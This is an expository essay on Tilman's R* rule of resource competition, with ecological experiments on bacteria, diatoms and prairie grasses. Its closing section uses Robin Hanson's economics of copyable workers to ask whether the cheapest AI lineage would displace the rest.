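# Resource competition among AI lineages: whether the cheapest per unit of work excludes the rest

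## The R* rule: why the lowest resource requirement wins

The R* rule (pronounced "R-star") is a principle of ecology about competition for a scarce resource, such as food, nutrients, water or light. When one resource limits several species in the same place, the species that can keep its numbers steady at the lowest level of that resource eventually displaces the others. The ecologist David Tilman set out the theory behind the rule in *Resources* (1980) and used it in *Resource Competition and Community Structure* (1982) to explain why so many kinds of plants and animals exist. Ecologists have since tested it on algae, bacteria and grasses.

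The reasoning depends on very little biology beyond populations that multiply, lose members and draw on a common supply. AI agents resemble such populations in some respects. People or programs can copy them, and every running copy needs processing capacity and electricity, which somebody has to pay for. An AI lineage is an AI model with its running copies and the successors that come from it. If lineages competed for chips as algae compete for phosphate, the lineage with the lowest resource requirement would eventually displace the others. Few authors have made this comparison directly, and its usefulness depends on how closely AI lineages fit the details of the ecological rule.

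Species can compete without meeting. An alga that takes up phosphate leaves less in the water for other algae, and that alone can starve a rival species. Ecologists call this exploitative competition, as opposed to interference, in which competitors fight, poison or block one another. Tilman defines a resource as anything that a population consumes and that raises the population's growth rate, over some range, as more of it becomes available. Warmth may also speed growth, but it is not a resource because algae do not use it up. The limiting resource is the one whose shortage stops the population from growing, so only more of that resource would allow more individuals.

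### Gause, Hardin and competitive exclusion

The Soviet biologist Georgy Gause ran the experiments that made exclusion famous. In *The Struggle for Existence*, Gause (1934) remarked that biologists at the end of the nineteenth century had argued a great deal about the struggle for existence but had scarcely tried to find out what it consisted of. He first grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal, separately, and both reached large populations. When he then grew them together, *P. aurelia* kept growing well while *P. caudatum* declined to extinction. Textbooks still include this result, for instance Macmillan's *Competition for a limiting resource*.

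Ecologists generalized results like these into the principle of competitive exclusion, which says that when the same single resource limits all competitors, all but one disappear. Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, stated it as "Complete competitors cannot coexist", and added that he had chosen each of the four words for its ambiguity, because nobody yet knew the principle's exact limits. He explained that if two populations do not interbreed, make their living in precisely the same way and occupy the same territory, and one multiplies even slightly faster than the other, the faster one will completely displace the slower. Hardin thought it almost always safe to assume a difference in growth rates, since no two real processes run at exactly equal rates.

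He illustrated the point with an imaginary savings bank. It has two depositors and pays one of them 2 percent compound interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined funds reach two million dollars, the bank seizes one million, taking from each depositor in proportion to his holdings. The seizures don't change the ratio between the accounts, but each interest payment shifts it slightly toward the second depositor, who eventually has all the money.

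The competitive exclusion principle came to be named after Gause largely by accident. Hardin traces the name to the ornithologist David Lack, who changed his mind about the beaks of Galápagos finches after reading Gause and credited him generously. Gause had not drawn such a general conclusion from his experiments. The American naturalist Joseph Grinnell had come much closer in 1904, when he wrote that two species with about the same food habits would not stay evenly balanced for long and that one would crowd out the other.

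Hardin admitted that no single experiment can refute the exclusion principle. If two similar species go on living together, an ecologist who believes in the principle will look for a hidden difference between them and will probably find one. Hardin compared the principle with Newton's first law of motion, which nobody can test by itself either, because no body is free of outside forces. That is a fair defence of a premise within a larger theory, but Hardin also conceded that the principle does not predict which species will win. He cited the work of Thomas Park, who for more than a decade kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always died out, but under some fixed conditions it was not always the same one.

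Hardin also applied the principle to economics, where he thought people used it constantly without stating it. He quoted the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who in 1883 considered two merchants selling identical goods. Whichever merchant cuts his price takes all the trade, so there is no limit to how far the price can fall. Hardin thought unrestrained competition ends with one victor. Firms that doubt they will win form cartels or sell a slightly different product protected by a patent, and governments pass laws against monopoly. Human competitors can thus change the terms of a contest during it, which *Paramecium* cannot do.

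### From describing outcomes to predicting them

The mathematics behind exclusion in Gause's day came from Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. In their equations each species grows more slowly as its own numbers rise, and also as its competitor's numbers rise. For the first of two species the usual form is

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + αN₂)/C₁)

where N₁ and N₂ are the two populations, r₁ is the growth rate of the first species when it is rare, and C₁ is the number of individuals that its surroundings can support. The competition coefficient α expresses how much one individual of the second species holds back the first, compared with one more individual of the first species itself.

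The difficulty with α is that the equation doesn't explain why the second species holds back the first, or give an ecologist a way to find the coefficient without growing the two together, by which time the outcome is already visible. Hsu (1993) points out in *Models in Microbial Ecology and Related Problems* that the coefficients are not physical quantities that one can measure before the experiment. Tilman accepts that the equations validly describe competition at steady state, but calls them more descriptive than predictive. He recalls that Gause had to rely on intuition to estimate how inhibitory substances would affect competition between two yeasts.

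Ecologists also cannot infer why a species won if they know only the outcome. The Lotka–Volterra equations allow four outcomes: the first species wins, the second wins, both persist, or the winner depends on the starting numbers. *Exploitative Competition of Microorganisms for Two Complementary Nutrients in Continuous Cultures* (Hsu, Cheng and Hubbell, 1981) showed that each can arise from several different patterns of consumption.

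Tilman's remedy was to put the resource itself into the equations. He argued that predicting the outcome requires knowing how fast the resource arrives, how fast each species consumes it, how each species' growth responds to it, and how fast each species loses individuals. An experimenter can measure each species' growth response alone, before growing the competitors together. Robert MacArthur, another founder of resource theory, had warned in 1972 that a model that includes the mechanism must fit the particular species, and so loses the generality of the older equations. To address this, Tilman sorted resources into a few classes by how growth depends on them, so that one method would cover many species. The method is very simple when there is only one resource.

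### The model

Let N be the number of individuals of one competitor and R the level of the resource, for instance the concentration of phosphate in the water. Each individual produces f(R) new individuals per day, and the population loses a fraction m of its members per day to death, predators or outflow. Then

dN/dt = N(f(R) − m)

Every competitor has an equation of this form with its own f and its own m. The resource needs an equation too. For two competitors, A and B, a common choice is

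dR/dt = a(S − R) − q_A f_A(R)N_A − q_B f_B(R)N_B

S is the level the resource would reach if nothing consumed it, and a sets how quickly it returns towards that level. q is the amount of resource that goes into each new individual. The first term is supply and the other two are consumption. A and B affect each other only by changing R, since neither's numbers appear in the other's growth equation.

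The chemostat, a piece of microbiology equipment, behaves almost exactly like this. A pump feeds fresh medium into a stirred vessel at a constant rate, and an overflow carries out medium and organisms at the same rate. One nutrient in the medium is scarce, and everything else the organisms need is abundant. The experimenter sets both the supply and the losses by adjusting the pump. Hsu describes the chemostat as the laboratory version of a very simple lake.

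For the growth response, the usual choice is a curve that rises steeply and then flattens:

f(R) = rR/(K + R)

As the resource becomes abundant, growth approaches its maximum, r, because an organism can take up and process only so much in a day. The constant K is the resource level at which growth is half of r, so a species with a low K grows well even when the resource is scarce.

R* is the resource level at which growth exactly equals losses. To find it, set f(R*) equal to m and solve:

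rR*/(K + R*) = m

rR* = mK + mR*

R* = Km/(r − m)

The population grows when the resource level is above R* and shrinks when it is below. The formula makes sense only if r exceeds m, since a species that loses members faster than it can ever replace them dies out at any resource level. The supply level S must also exceed R* for the species to survive, even without rivals. Hsu calls the same expression the "break-even" concentration, and *A graphical theory of competition on spatial resource gradients* (Ryabov and Blasius, 2011) uses it for two resources at a time.

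S does not appear in the formula. If an experimenter doubles the nutrient in the inflow and changes nothing else, the population grows until it consumes the extra, and the concentration left in the vessel returns to its earlier level.

### Why the lowest R* wins

Suppose A is alone in the vessel and its population has stopped changing. The resource is then at A's R*, because at any higher level A would still be growing and consuming more. Now a few individuals of B arrive, and B has a lower R*. The resource is above the level B needs to maintain its population, so B multiplies.

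As B multiplies, it consumes more, and the resource drops below A's R*. A now loses individuals faster than it replaces them. Its decline frees some resource, but this does not stop A's decline, because B keeps growing and drawing the resource down until it reaches B's own R*. At that level B holds steady while A keeps shrinking. Both could hold steady at the same resource level only if their R* values were exactly equal.

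In the opposite case, B has settled first and a few individuals of A arrive. B has already reduced the resource below the level A needs, so A declines from the first day. The order of arrival therefore doesn't change which one wins.

Testing whether a newcomer can grow at the resource level a resident has left behind covers only the case where the newcomer is rare. A mathematical proof covers the other cases. Hsu states the theorem for two species in a chemostat. If species 1 has the lower R* and the supply level exceeds both species' R*, then from any starting numbers above zero, the resource settles at species 1's R*, species 1 settles at a positive population, and species 2 goes to zero. The proof constructs a quantity that never increases over time, which rules out endless cycles and settling at any other state.

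### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, and resource levels are in arbitrary units. Species A has a higher maximum growth rate than species B (r = 1.0 per day, compared with 0.6), but B needs less of the resource to grow well (K = 1, compared with 4 for A).

| Species | r (per day) | K | R* when m = 0.25 | R* when m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 4 | 1.33 | 4 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | 0.71 | 5 |

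If losses are 0.25 a day and the resource starts at 20, A initially grows by 0.58 a day after losses and doubles in about 29 hours, while B takes more than two days to double. A therefore appears to be winning during the first week. As both populations consume the resource, its level falls. At 3.5 the two grow at the same rate, and below that B grows faster. At 1.33 A stops growing, while B would still double about every seven and a half days. B continues to draw the resource down to 0.71, where A produces only 0.15 new individuals per head per day against losses of 0.25, so its population halves about every seven days.

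If only the losses change, rising to 0.5 a day, the order reverses. A's R* is now 4 and B's is 5, so A wins. Both species need more resource to offset the higher losses, and A grows faster than B when the resource is more plentiful. The switch comes at m = 0.467, the growth rate of both species at the resource level of 3.5, where their growth curves cross. At losses of 0.6 or more, B cannot survive.

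Hardin wrote of one population multiplying faster than another as though each had a single growth rate, like the two depositors, but real growth rates depend on how much resource there is. In the example, A multiplies faster than B over most of the range of resource levels. A still loses when losses are 0.25, because B brings the resource down to a level at which B grows faster than A.

### Why the most frugal species can lose

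It is tempting to read the rule as a victory for thrift. Thrift does help, but R* combines it with other things. The maximum growth rate r is itself a product: the most resource that an individual can take up in a day, v, multiplied by the number of new individuals it makes from each unit, e. Putting r = ev into the formula gives

R* = Km/(ev − m)

Only e measures frugality in the ordinary sense. K and v describe how well the species obtains the resource, and m describes how fast it loses members.

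A species can exclude a competitor that uses the resource more efficiently. Consider two more invented species, both with losses of 0.25 a day. The thrifty one makes two new individuals from each unit of resource, but it takes up at most 0.3 units a day and has a K of 4, so its R* is 2.86. The wasteful one makes only half an individual per unit, but it can take up 2 units a day and has a K of 1, so its R* is 0.33. The wasteful species wins because its R* is lower. In a chemostat with a supply level of 20, the thrifty species alone would maintain a population of about 34, while the wasteful species that replaces it maintains about 10.

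All else equal, better conversion lowers R*. If the wasteful species doubled its yield per unit, its R* would fall from 0.33 to 0.14. A species can also have a low R* because it has a low death rate. With an r of only 0.5, a K of 2 and losses of 0.05 a day, a species has an R* of 0.22, which is lower than the wasteful species' original 0.33.

### What the rule assumes

The conclusion follows from six conditions. A single resource limits every competitor, and it is mixed well enough that they all face the same level. The supply is steady, each competitor's losses are constant, and competitors affect one another only through consumption. Finally, the competition lasts long enough for the losers to disappear.

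A second limiting resource can allow a second species to persist. Ecologists have often generalised this to the claim that *n* species need at least *n* resources to coexist, but that claim is less well supported than the rule for one resource. Armstrong and McGehee (1976), in *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, found that all earlier attempts to prove it had made the very restrictive assumption that growth rates are linear functions. They built a model in which any number of species persist on four resources.

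Good mixing matters because the winner excludes others only from places where it has drawn the resource down. Ryabov and Blasius modelled a habitat with two resources that enter from opposite ends, as light enters the sea from above and many nutrients from below. In such a habitat, differences in growth rate, mortality or the ability to spread can let a species persist beside, or displace, a competitor with lower requirements. Two species can also coexist on one nutrient in a row of connected chemostats, where the concentration changes from vessel to vessel. Hsu reports conditions for this coexistence, and calculations that suggest it becomes more likely with more vessels.

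When the supply rises and falls, the resource never settles at any competitor's R*. In the worked example, A grows faster when the level is above 3.5 and B grows faster when it is below, so each could increase its share during part of every cycle. Hsu's survey includes numerical studies in which two species persist on a nutrient whose inflow varies periodically. A living resource can fluctuate without any outside variation. When predator and prey numbers rise and fall in turn, two predator species can sometimes persist on a single prey species.

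Varying losses can have the same effect. Hsu describes coexistence in models of wastewater treatment where the flow through the tank changes periodically. If losses moved back and forth across 0.467, A and B would keep switching which had the lower R*. Harsh conditions may prevent competition from developing at all. Savile (1960) writes in *Limitations of the Competitive Exclusion Principle* that in the Arctic the physical environment frequently overrides competition, and that related plants with extremely similar requirements often grow side by side.

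The R* rule assumes that competitors interact only through consumption, which is a problem for the best-known example of exclusion, the *Paramecium* experiments. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media on the growth of a mixed population*, concluded that *P. caudatum* increased faster but *P. aurelia* was better at withstanding waste products. *P. aurelia* could therefore win where accumulated waste mattered more than rapid use of the food. The experiments are good evidence that one species can eliminate a similar one, but poor evidence for the R* rule, which does not account for poisoning. Adding a poison to the equations can change the result entirely. Hsu discusses a model in which one species is susceptible to an inhibitor while the other resists it and removes it from the water, and both can persist in a repeating cycle.

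Exclusion takes longer the more similar the competitors are. Once B has settled at its R* in the worked example, A needs about twenty halvings, or roughly 140 days, to fall from a million individuals to one. If A had the same r as B and a K only one percent higher, each halving would take about 480 days and the same decline about 26 years. The ratio between the accounts of Hardin's depositors would take some 7,000 years to double if interest were paid yearly. Hardin had geological time in mind, and even a difference that small is decisive over millions of years.

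Experiments have to stop much sooner. In one chemostat trial that Hsu describes, a dose of antibiotic had given two strains of *Escherichia coli* almost the same R*, and both were still present when the run ended after 120 hours. Coexistence means that two competitors persist together and that each can recover when it becomes rare. Five days is too short to distinguish this from an exclusion too slow to notice. Few natural habitats keep their losses constant for 26 years, and if two close competitors differ in both r and K, a change in losses can reverse which one has the lower R* before either has disappeared.

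## How well the rule has done in experiments with algae, bacteria and grasses

A test of the R* rule starts by measuring each species' R* separately. One method is to grow a species at several concentrations of the resource, fit r and K to its growth rates, and calculate R* for the loss rate it will have in the competition experiment. A slower method, which needs no growth curve, is to grow the species alone until its numbers stop changing and then measure the concentration left in the water, which is its R*. *Stable coexistence of equivalent nutrient competitors through niche differentiation* used the slower method with marine plankton, measuring the dissolved nitrogen left in cultures short of nitrogen and the dissolved phosphorus left in cultures short of phosphorus.

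### Three contests between bacteria

Hansen and Hubbell (1980), in *Single-Nutrient Microbial Competition*, measured strains of bacteria grown separately, predicted which would win, and then grew them together in chemostats. The strains could not make the amino acid tryptophan, so they depended on the scarce supply in the medium. Each of the three experiments varied a different part of the formula for R*.

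| Contest | r (per hour) | K (micrograms per litre) | R* (micrograms per litre) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Escherichia coli* against *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | 0.81 and 0.91 | 3.0 and 310 | 0.24 and 21.9 | *E. coli* won |
| Two strains of *E. coli* | 0.68 and 0.96 | 1.6 for both | 0.198 and 0.135 | The second strain won |
| The same two strains with an antibiotic | Nearly equal | 1.6 for both | Nearly equal | Both persisted |

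In the first contest *Pseudomonas* had the higher maximum growth rate, but it needed about a hundred times as much tryptophan as *E. coli* to reach half its maximum rate, and its R* was about ninety times as high. Once *E. coli* had reduced the tryptophan to its own R*, *Pseudomonas* would scarcely have grown, and the outflow, at 0.06 an hour, would have halved its numbers about every 12 hours.

In the second contest, the two strains had the same K, and the one with the higher r won. In the third, Hansen and Hubbell added nalidixic acid, an antibiotic that slowed the faster strain without harming the other. This is the 120-hour trial Hsu describes, in which both strains were still present at the end. If the difference in R* from the second contest had remained, the losing strain would have fallen at least fourteenfold in 120 hours. The antibiotic therefore removed most of the difference.

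All three forecasts were correct, but the outcomes were not especially hard to predict. In the first two contests, the winner grew faster than the loser at every tryptophan concentration in the vessel. *Pseudomonas* would have grown faster than *E. coli* only above about 2,500 micrograms per litre, roughly 25 times the concentration in the inflow. Neither contest had a change of lead like the one in the worked example above.

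### Algae that change places

A harder test is to predict when the winner will change. *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* reports such a test with two freshwater diatoms, *Asterionella formosa* and *Synedra ulna*. Diatoms are algae with glassy shells, which they build from silicate, and in many of these contests silicate was the only nutrient in short supply. (Tilman's better-known diatom experiments involved phosphate as well, and so belong to the theory of two resources.)

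The experimenters let each alga adjust to a range of temperatures and measured how its growth responded to silicate at each one. The curves implied that *Asterionella* would displace *Synedra* below 20 °C and be displaced by it above 20 °C. Competition experiments at temperatures from 8 °C to 24 °C confirmed both predictions. The model also roughly predicted how the two populations and the silicate level changed before reaching the final result.

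At 20 °C the two algae showed no significant difference in their silicate requirements, yet *Synedra* won from every starting mixture. The most likely reason is that even a very small advantage eventually decides a contest, but growth measurements can miss it. Two measured R* values that look equal may still differ by less than the measurement error, so forecasts are least reliable for close competitors.

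Miyazaki, Takeya and colleagues reported a more serious discrepancy in *Effects of Ammonium Concentration and Dilution on the Competition*. The formula for R* does not include the supply level S, so the loss rate at which the winner switches from one species to the other should be the same however much nutrient is supplied. Miyazaki and colleagues grew the cyanobacterium *Microcystis novacekii* and the green alga *Scenedesmus quadricauda* on ammonium, and found that the switching point moved when they changed the ammonium concentration. A richer supply produces a denser culture, which shades itself more and accumulates more waste. Either effect could have influenced the competition, and the single-resource model leaves out both.

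Equations for how each competitor consumes and grows can still predict the outcome when the R* rule does not apply, provided that the experimenter also knows the timing of the supply. *Competition between two microbial populations* describes bacteria feeding on phenol, an industrial pollutant, in a tank that operators fill and partly empty in repeated cycles. The supply is never steady, so the species with the lower R* need not always win. The model predicted that neither species, one species or both could survive, depending on how the operators ran the tank, and that under some settings the outcome would depend on the starting conditions. Experiments confirmed these predictions and closely matched the forecast amounts of phenol and of each species.

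### Prairie grasses at Cedar Creek

It is harder to test the rule on grasses than on microbes, because grasses live for years, grow in soil that can't be kept mixed, and compete for light as well as nutrients. The main experiments took place at Cedar Creek in Minnesota, on prairie where nitrogen limits plant growth. Wedin and Tilman (1993), in *Competition Among Grasses Along a Nitrogen Gradient*, grew four perennial grasses for five years, alone and in pairs. Their plots ranged from pure sand to pure black soil, and some additional plots received nitrogen fertilizer.

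The experimenters started the contests in three ways. In some plots they sowed both species at once. In others they sowed one species into a year-old stand of the other. In the rest, they grew the two species side by side for a year with a divider between them, then removed it. Under the R* rule, the outcome should eventually be the same in all three cases. If plants instead win by getting established first and taking most of the supply, the head start should decide the result.

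Wedin and Tilman grew each species alone and estimated its R* from the nitrogen left in the soil. They measured both forms that plants take up, nitrate and ammonium.

| Pair | Nitrate left when grown alone | Ammonium left when grown alone | Result on the sand and soil mixtures by year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Schizachyrium* and *Poa* | Lower under *Schizachyrium* | Lower under *Schizachyrium* | *Schizachyrium* displaced or greatly reduced *Poa* |
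| *Schizachyrium* and *Agropyron* | Lower under *Schizachyrium* | Lower under *Schizachyrium* | *Schizachyrium* displaced or greatly reduced *Agropyron* |
| *Agropyron* and *Agrostis* | Lower under *Agropyron* | No significant difference | *Agropyron* displaced or greatly reduced *Agrostis* |
| *Poa* and *Agropyron* | No significant difference | Different | Neither displaced the other |

Nitrate levels correctly predicted the outcome for all four pairs. *Schizachyrium* won regardless of the wide range of starting conditions, which is strong evidence that it did so by drawing down the nitrogen. Nitrate levels did not differ between *Poa* and *Agropyron*, and any advantage one species had at the start remained five years later.

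The ammonium column shows how much the forecast depends on choosing the right resource. Someone using ammonium alone would have wrongly forecast a draw between *Agropyron* and *Agrostis* and a winner between *Poa* and *Agropyron*. The single-species plots grew at the same time as the mixed ones, so the experiment shows that nitrate levels correspond to the results, which is somewhat weaker evidence than a forecast made beforehand.

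In the fertilized plots, *Schizachyrium*, the best competitor for nitrogen, instead lost biomass when it grew with either *Poa* or *Agropyron*. The extra nitrogen had produced so much growth and dead litter that little light reached the ground. For three of the four pairs, the result after five years depended on the starting arrangement. Only *Agropyron* displaced its partner, *Agrostis*, from every start. Wedin and Tilman could not rule out that competition for light favors whichever plant is established first. A tall plant shades a short one without being shaded in return, whereas two root systems in the same soil face roughly the same nitrate concentration.

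Dybzinski and Tilman (2007), in *Resource use patterns predict long-term outcomes of plant competition*, used light as well as nitrate to predict which species would persist. They grew six prairie perennials alone and measured each one's R* for nitrate and its I*, the equivalent level for light. They then followed eight pairs of species for 11 years. In six pairs, one species had both the lower R* and the lower I*, and it excluded the other. In the remaining two, each species had the lower value for one resource, and both persisted, though it remained unclear whether competition for nitrate and light fully explained this.

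The rule correctly predicted the winner in all six pairs over 11 years, but each winner was better at obtaining both nitrogen and light, so these results alone do not show which resource mattered. The speed of exclusion helps to separate their effects. Differences in R* affected it more where the soil was poor in nitrogen, and differences in I* affected it more where nitrogen was abundant and light was scarce. Exclusion was also slower when the competitors' requirements were more similar, as the theory predicts.

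Dybzinski and Tilman had made their plots unusually favourable to exclusion. The soil was uniform, they sowed densely and watered regularly, and there was little disturbance or grazing. Since so few of their pairs coexisted there, they suggested that other mechanisms help maintain the many species in natural grassland. The rule has also worked for plants outside Cedar Creek. _A Mechanistic Study of Plant and Microbial Controls over R* for Nitrogen_ lists successful predictions from California grasslands and alpine meadows as well as Midwestern prairies.

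### Plants that behave differently in company

Predicting the winner from plants grown alone means assuming that they will forage the same way beside a competitor. Padilla, Mommer and colleagues (2013), in *Early Root Overproduction Not Triggered by Nutrients Decisive for Competitive Success Belowground*, found that the herb *Plantago* outcompeted the grass *Festuca*, although *Festuca* had been expected to win because it depleted soil nitrate faster when each was grown alone. *Plantago* produced far more root beside *Festuca* than among its own kind, and suppressed the grass without first taking more of the nutrients.

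This is weaker evidence against the rule than it may seem, because R* is the level to which a plant can lower nitrate, not the speed at which it does so, and a short experiment may end before nitrate reaches that level. The result is still a problem for the method, since measuring *Plantago* alone would not have revealed how its roots respond to a competitor.

Ju and DeAngelis (2008), in _The R* rule and energy flux in a plant-nutrient ecosystem_, raised a similar doubt using a theoretical model. Their model trees competed for nutrients and light, and could divide their energy between leaves, roots and wood. The trees that put the most energy into roots drew nutrients down furthest, but they did not win, and neither did the trees with the highest energy intake. Because the model includes two resources, it does not contradict the single-resource rule, but it shows why being good at meeting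 one requirement may predict little about the success of an organism that must divide its effort among several.

### Counting successes and failures

In *A Critical Review of Twenty Years' Use of the Resource-Ratio Theory* (2005), Miller and colleagues went through 1,333 papers that cited Tilman's 1980 article or 1982 book to count how often his predictions had succeeded. Resource-ratio theory is Tilman's wider theory, which covers several resources and includes the R* rule. Only 26 studies contained well-designed tests, and these yielded 42 separate tests of individual predictions. About 75 percent of the tests supported the theory.

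Miller and colleagues counted eight experimental papers in favour of the R* rule and five against. The prediction that the dominant species changes with the ratio of available resources held in 13 of 16 tests. Most of the other predictions had too few tests to support a general conclusion.

Other ecologists disputed the R* count. Wilson, Spijkerman and Huisman (2007), in _Is There Really Insufficient Support for Tilman's R* Concept?_, knew some of the five papers counted against the rule and did not believe that they contradicted it. They re-examined all 13 papers and concluded that 12 supported the rule and that the conditions in the other did not allow a proper test. They added that the microbial and aquatic literature contained many more experiments consistent with the rule. According to *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities*, Wilson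 and colleagues found strong support for the rule in 23 of 25 phytoplankton studies.

Miller, Burns and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating support for the resource-ratio hypothesis*, replied that they too had found that most well-conducted experiments supported the theory. They complained that relatively few papers had tested it well, most tests were in laboratories or small artificial systems with freshwater algae and plants, and predictions about supply and consumption rates in particular needed more work.

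The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. Wilson and colleagues claimed strong support "at least from studies with bacteria, phytoplankton, and zooplankton", which are mostly the organisms that Miller and colleagues thought had received too much of the attention. Different specialists read the same papers and scored the R* rule first at eight out of 13 and then at 12 out of 12, so neither figure is a precise success rate. A count of published papers also leaves out failed contests that nobody wrote up.

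Later work has broadened the evidence only slowly. Brauer, Stomp and Huisman (2012) listed highly controlled tests of the wider theory with bacteria, phytoplankton, zooplankton and land plants, but their only land-plant example was the 11-year experiment at Cedar Creek. In 2025, *Mechanistic prediction of community composition across resource conditions and species richness* still described direct empirical studies of this approach as rare.

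### What a fair test requires

Microbes are well suited to testing the rule because they reproduce quickly. At losses of 0.075 an hour, the rate in Hansen and Hubbell's second contest, a steady chemostat population replaces itself about every 13 hours, so a five-day trial covers nine replacements. Researchers can also control supply, losses and mixing in a chemostat. Wedin and Tilman needed five years to test four pairs of grasses, and they controlled much less. The disadvantage of fast reproduction is that R* can evolve when a resource is scarce, so a measurement from the start of a long trial may no longer describe the population at the end.

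The same procedure would work for any competitors that can be run alone with control over what each receives. The experimenter should first identify the limiting resource by adding more of it alone and checking that the population grows. The next step is to measure each competitor separately, under the conditions and losses it will face in the contest, and estimate the error. Before the contest starts, the experimenter should predict the winner, state which changes in conditions would reverse the result, and mark the pairs that are too close to call. The contest should be run from several starting mixtures and last much longer than the predicted time to exclusion.

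Experimenters also need to measure the resource during the contest, or they could credit the R* rule for a win that had another cause. A competitor that declines while the resource is still above its own R* must be losing for some other reason, such as poisoning, shading or a rival that behaves differently when grown with others.

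## First view: one scarce resource leaves only the cheapest AI lineage

If Google needs a thousand human programmers, it has to hire a thousand people of uneven ability. If it could copy a worker as easily as a file, it would find the best one and make a thousand copies, and the second-best candidate would get none of the jobs. Slate Star Codex uses this example to explain the work of Robin Hanson, a George Mason University economist who has studied economies of copyable workers in unusual detail. Hanson wrote about copies of human brains, but his argument depends mostly on the workers being copyable, so it is still the best starting point for the view that one AI lineage will displace the rest.

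### Hanson's economy of copyable minds

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined that people would learn to scan a brain and run a working model of it on a computer before they learned to build human-level AI from scratch. The model would do the person's work equally well, and copies of it could run on other computers. Hanson called these models uploads, and later ems, short for emulations.

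His main example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't mind whether more lawyers like her exist. If somebody offered to pay for a copy of her, she might agree if the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living, even if it had to start out in debt for the price of its own computer. The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Each one adds to the supply of contract lawyers and pushes down the wage, until it reaches the lowest she would accept.

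A few such uploads are enough, as long as there are too many of them to collude to keep wages high. Every contract lawyer's wage then falls to near the lowest that any of these uploads will accept. Many of the earlier lawyers lose their work even though the total number of lawyers has risen, and a large fraction of those now working are copies of the upload that accepts the lowest wage. Hanson meant the wage per product, not per hour, so a fast worker with a high hourly rate can still be the cheapest.

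The wage in Hanson's example behaves much like the phosphate in a chemostat, though he does not mention R*. Each new copy lowers the wage, and the upload that can survive on the lowest wage brings it down to a level the others cannot live on. He also expected that uploads who copied themselves wildly, just because they liked having many copies, would become more numerous for a while and then fall behind in both wealth and numbers. The winners would be those whose spending on copies, skills and even leisure brought the highest long-term return.

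In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimates that once people have scanned 1,000 humans to compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful ways to adjust an emulated mind, or em, almost all wages will drop to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and supporting utilities. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson adds that skilled workers lose most of their extra pay, since a highly skilled em is as easy to copy as any other. An economy that now hires few lawyers and many janitors because lawyers are expensive would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors. The most important step in the argument for the first view is that copying makes talent plentiful, which leaves hardware as the limit on the number of workers.

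Hanson gave the wage a formula in an interview, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*:

wage = cost of hardware + (cost of training ÷ number of trained copies) + extra payoff

The first term is the cost of renting and running the computer. The second is the cost of training, split among all the copies, so a million dollars of training adds $1,000 per copy if there are a thousand copies but only $1 if there are a million. The third is the amount needed to get two productive ems to compete for the same type of job. It is plausibly included because no second em would pay to learn a trade if its arrival would immediately push the wage down to the cost of hardware alone.

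Competition over cost would also change how ems work. An em that works eight hours and rests for sixteen occupies its hardware all day. If its employer instead starts a rested copy at the beginning of each shift and ends it eight hours later, each hour of work needs only a third as much hardware. Hanson concluded that most working ems would be such short-lived copies. An original who refused to make them would have to charge up to three times as much for the same work, although its longer-lived copies would have more chance to learn from their work.

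Hanson expected ems to come first because he thought AI was progressing slowly. He told io9 that at the pace his colleagues reported, machines would need two to four centuries to match people in most areas. The AI agents that now do paid work came from training on data instead of scanned brains. The wage argument can still apply to them, because it requires only that copying is cheap, that every copy works as well as the original, and that hardware is most of what a copy costs. In one respect AI agents fit the argument better than ems do, because their operator can run another copy whenever the work brings in more than the copy costs, while Hanson's lawyer stops copying at the lowest wage she finds acceptable, which depends on her values.

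Caplan objected, in another post on Econlib, that humans would own ems and that ems would have no reason to organise themselves into groups of copies. AI companies own their models, so he may well be right about who makes the decisions and keeps the profit. But the argument about cost only requires that someone stop running copies that lose money, and an owner has as much reason to do that as an em.

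### How many clans, and why more than one

Hanson calls all the copies of one original human a clan. In *The Age of Em* he expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. He told MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that most ems would be copies of "the best few hundred humans". In 1994 he had suggested that the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job if making an upload cost far more than copying one. These numbers are guesses, not results derived from a model. Even with 1,000 clans, about one person in eight million would supply most of the workforce.

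The main reason to expect a thousand clans rather than one is that jobs differ, and the best lawyer is unlikely to be the best engineer. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, quotes him as expecting a few clans to dominate each occupation "in the same way each product category is now dominated by a few firms". Even if those few excluded all others from their occupation, the economy as a whole would still have many clans.

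Another of Hanson's reasons is that a large family of copies thinks alike, which could be a handicap in trades that depend on creativity. It might help in contract law, where standardised workers can build a shared reputation. He expects work teams to combine different styles of thinking. Market size also matters, because a clan that supplies 20 percent of a market of ten million workers needs at least two million members. Large clans would therefore tend to serve mass markets, and small clans niches.

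Those reasons do not fully explain why several clans would share one occupation. Overcoming Bias' *Boost For Being Best*, a draft passage for the paperback of *The Age of Em*, offers a partial answer. Hanson models the productivity of clans as ten billion independent draws from a distribution shaped like today's wages. In this model, the best clan at a task is four to five times as productive as the median human, but only a little over 3 percent more productive than the second-best clan and 5 percent more than the third.

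Under the strongest competition, the best clan can earn an extra wage equal at most to its lead over the runner-up. Hanson calculates that a 3 percent lead gives the best clan about 20 minutes of extra leisure in a ten-hour working day, while the second-best clan gets none. If the top two clans agreed on wages and competed only with the third, they could take about 30 and 10 minutes respectively. Hardin expected firms that doubt they can win to form this kind of cartel. The agreement would let the runner-up prosper, whereas open competition would leave it barely covering its costs.

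A 3 percent lead could decide an auction. Exclusion between closely matched species can take decades, but a bidder for computer time that offers one cent too little gets nothing. The 3 percent figure does not apply to AI, though, because it comes from choosing among billions of people. The gap between two AI models depends on their design and training and could be much larger or smaller.

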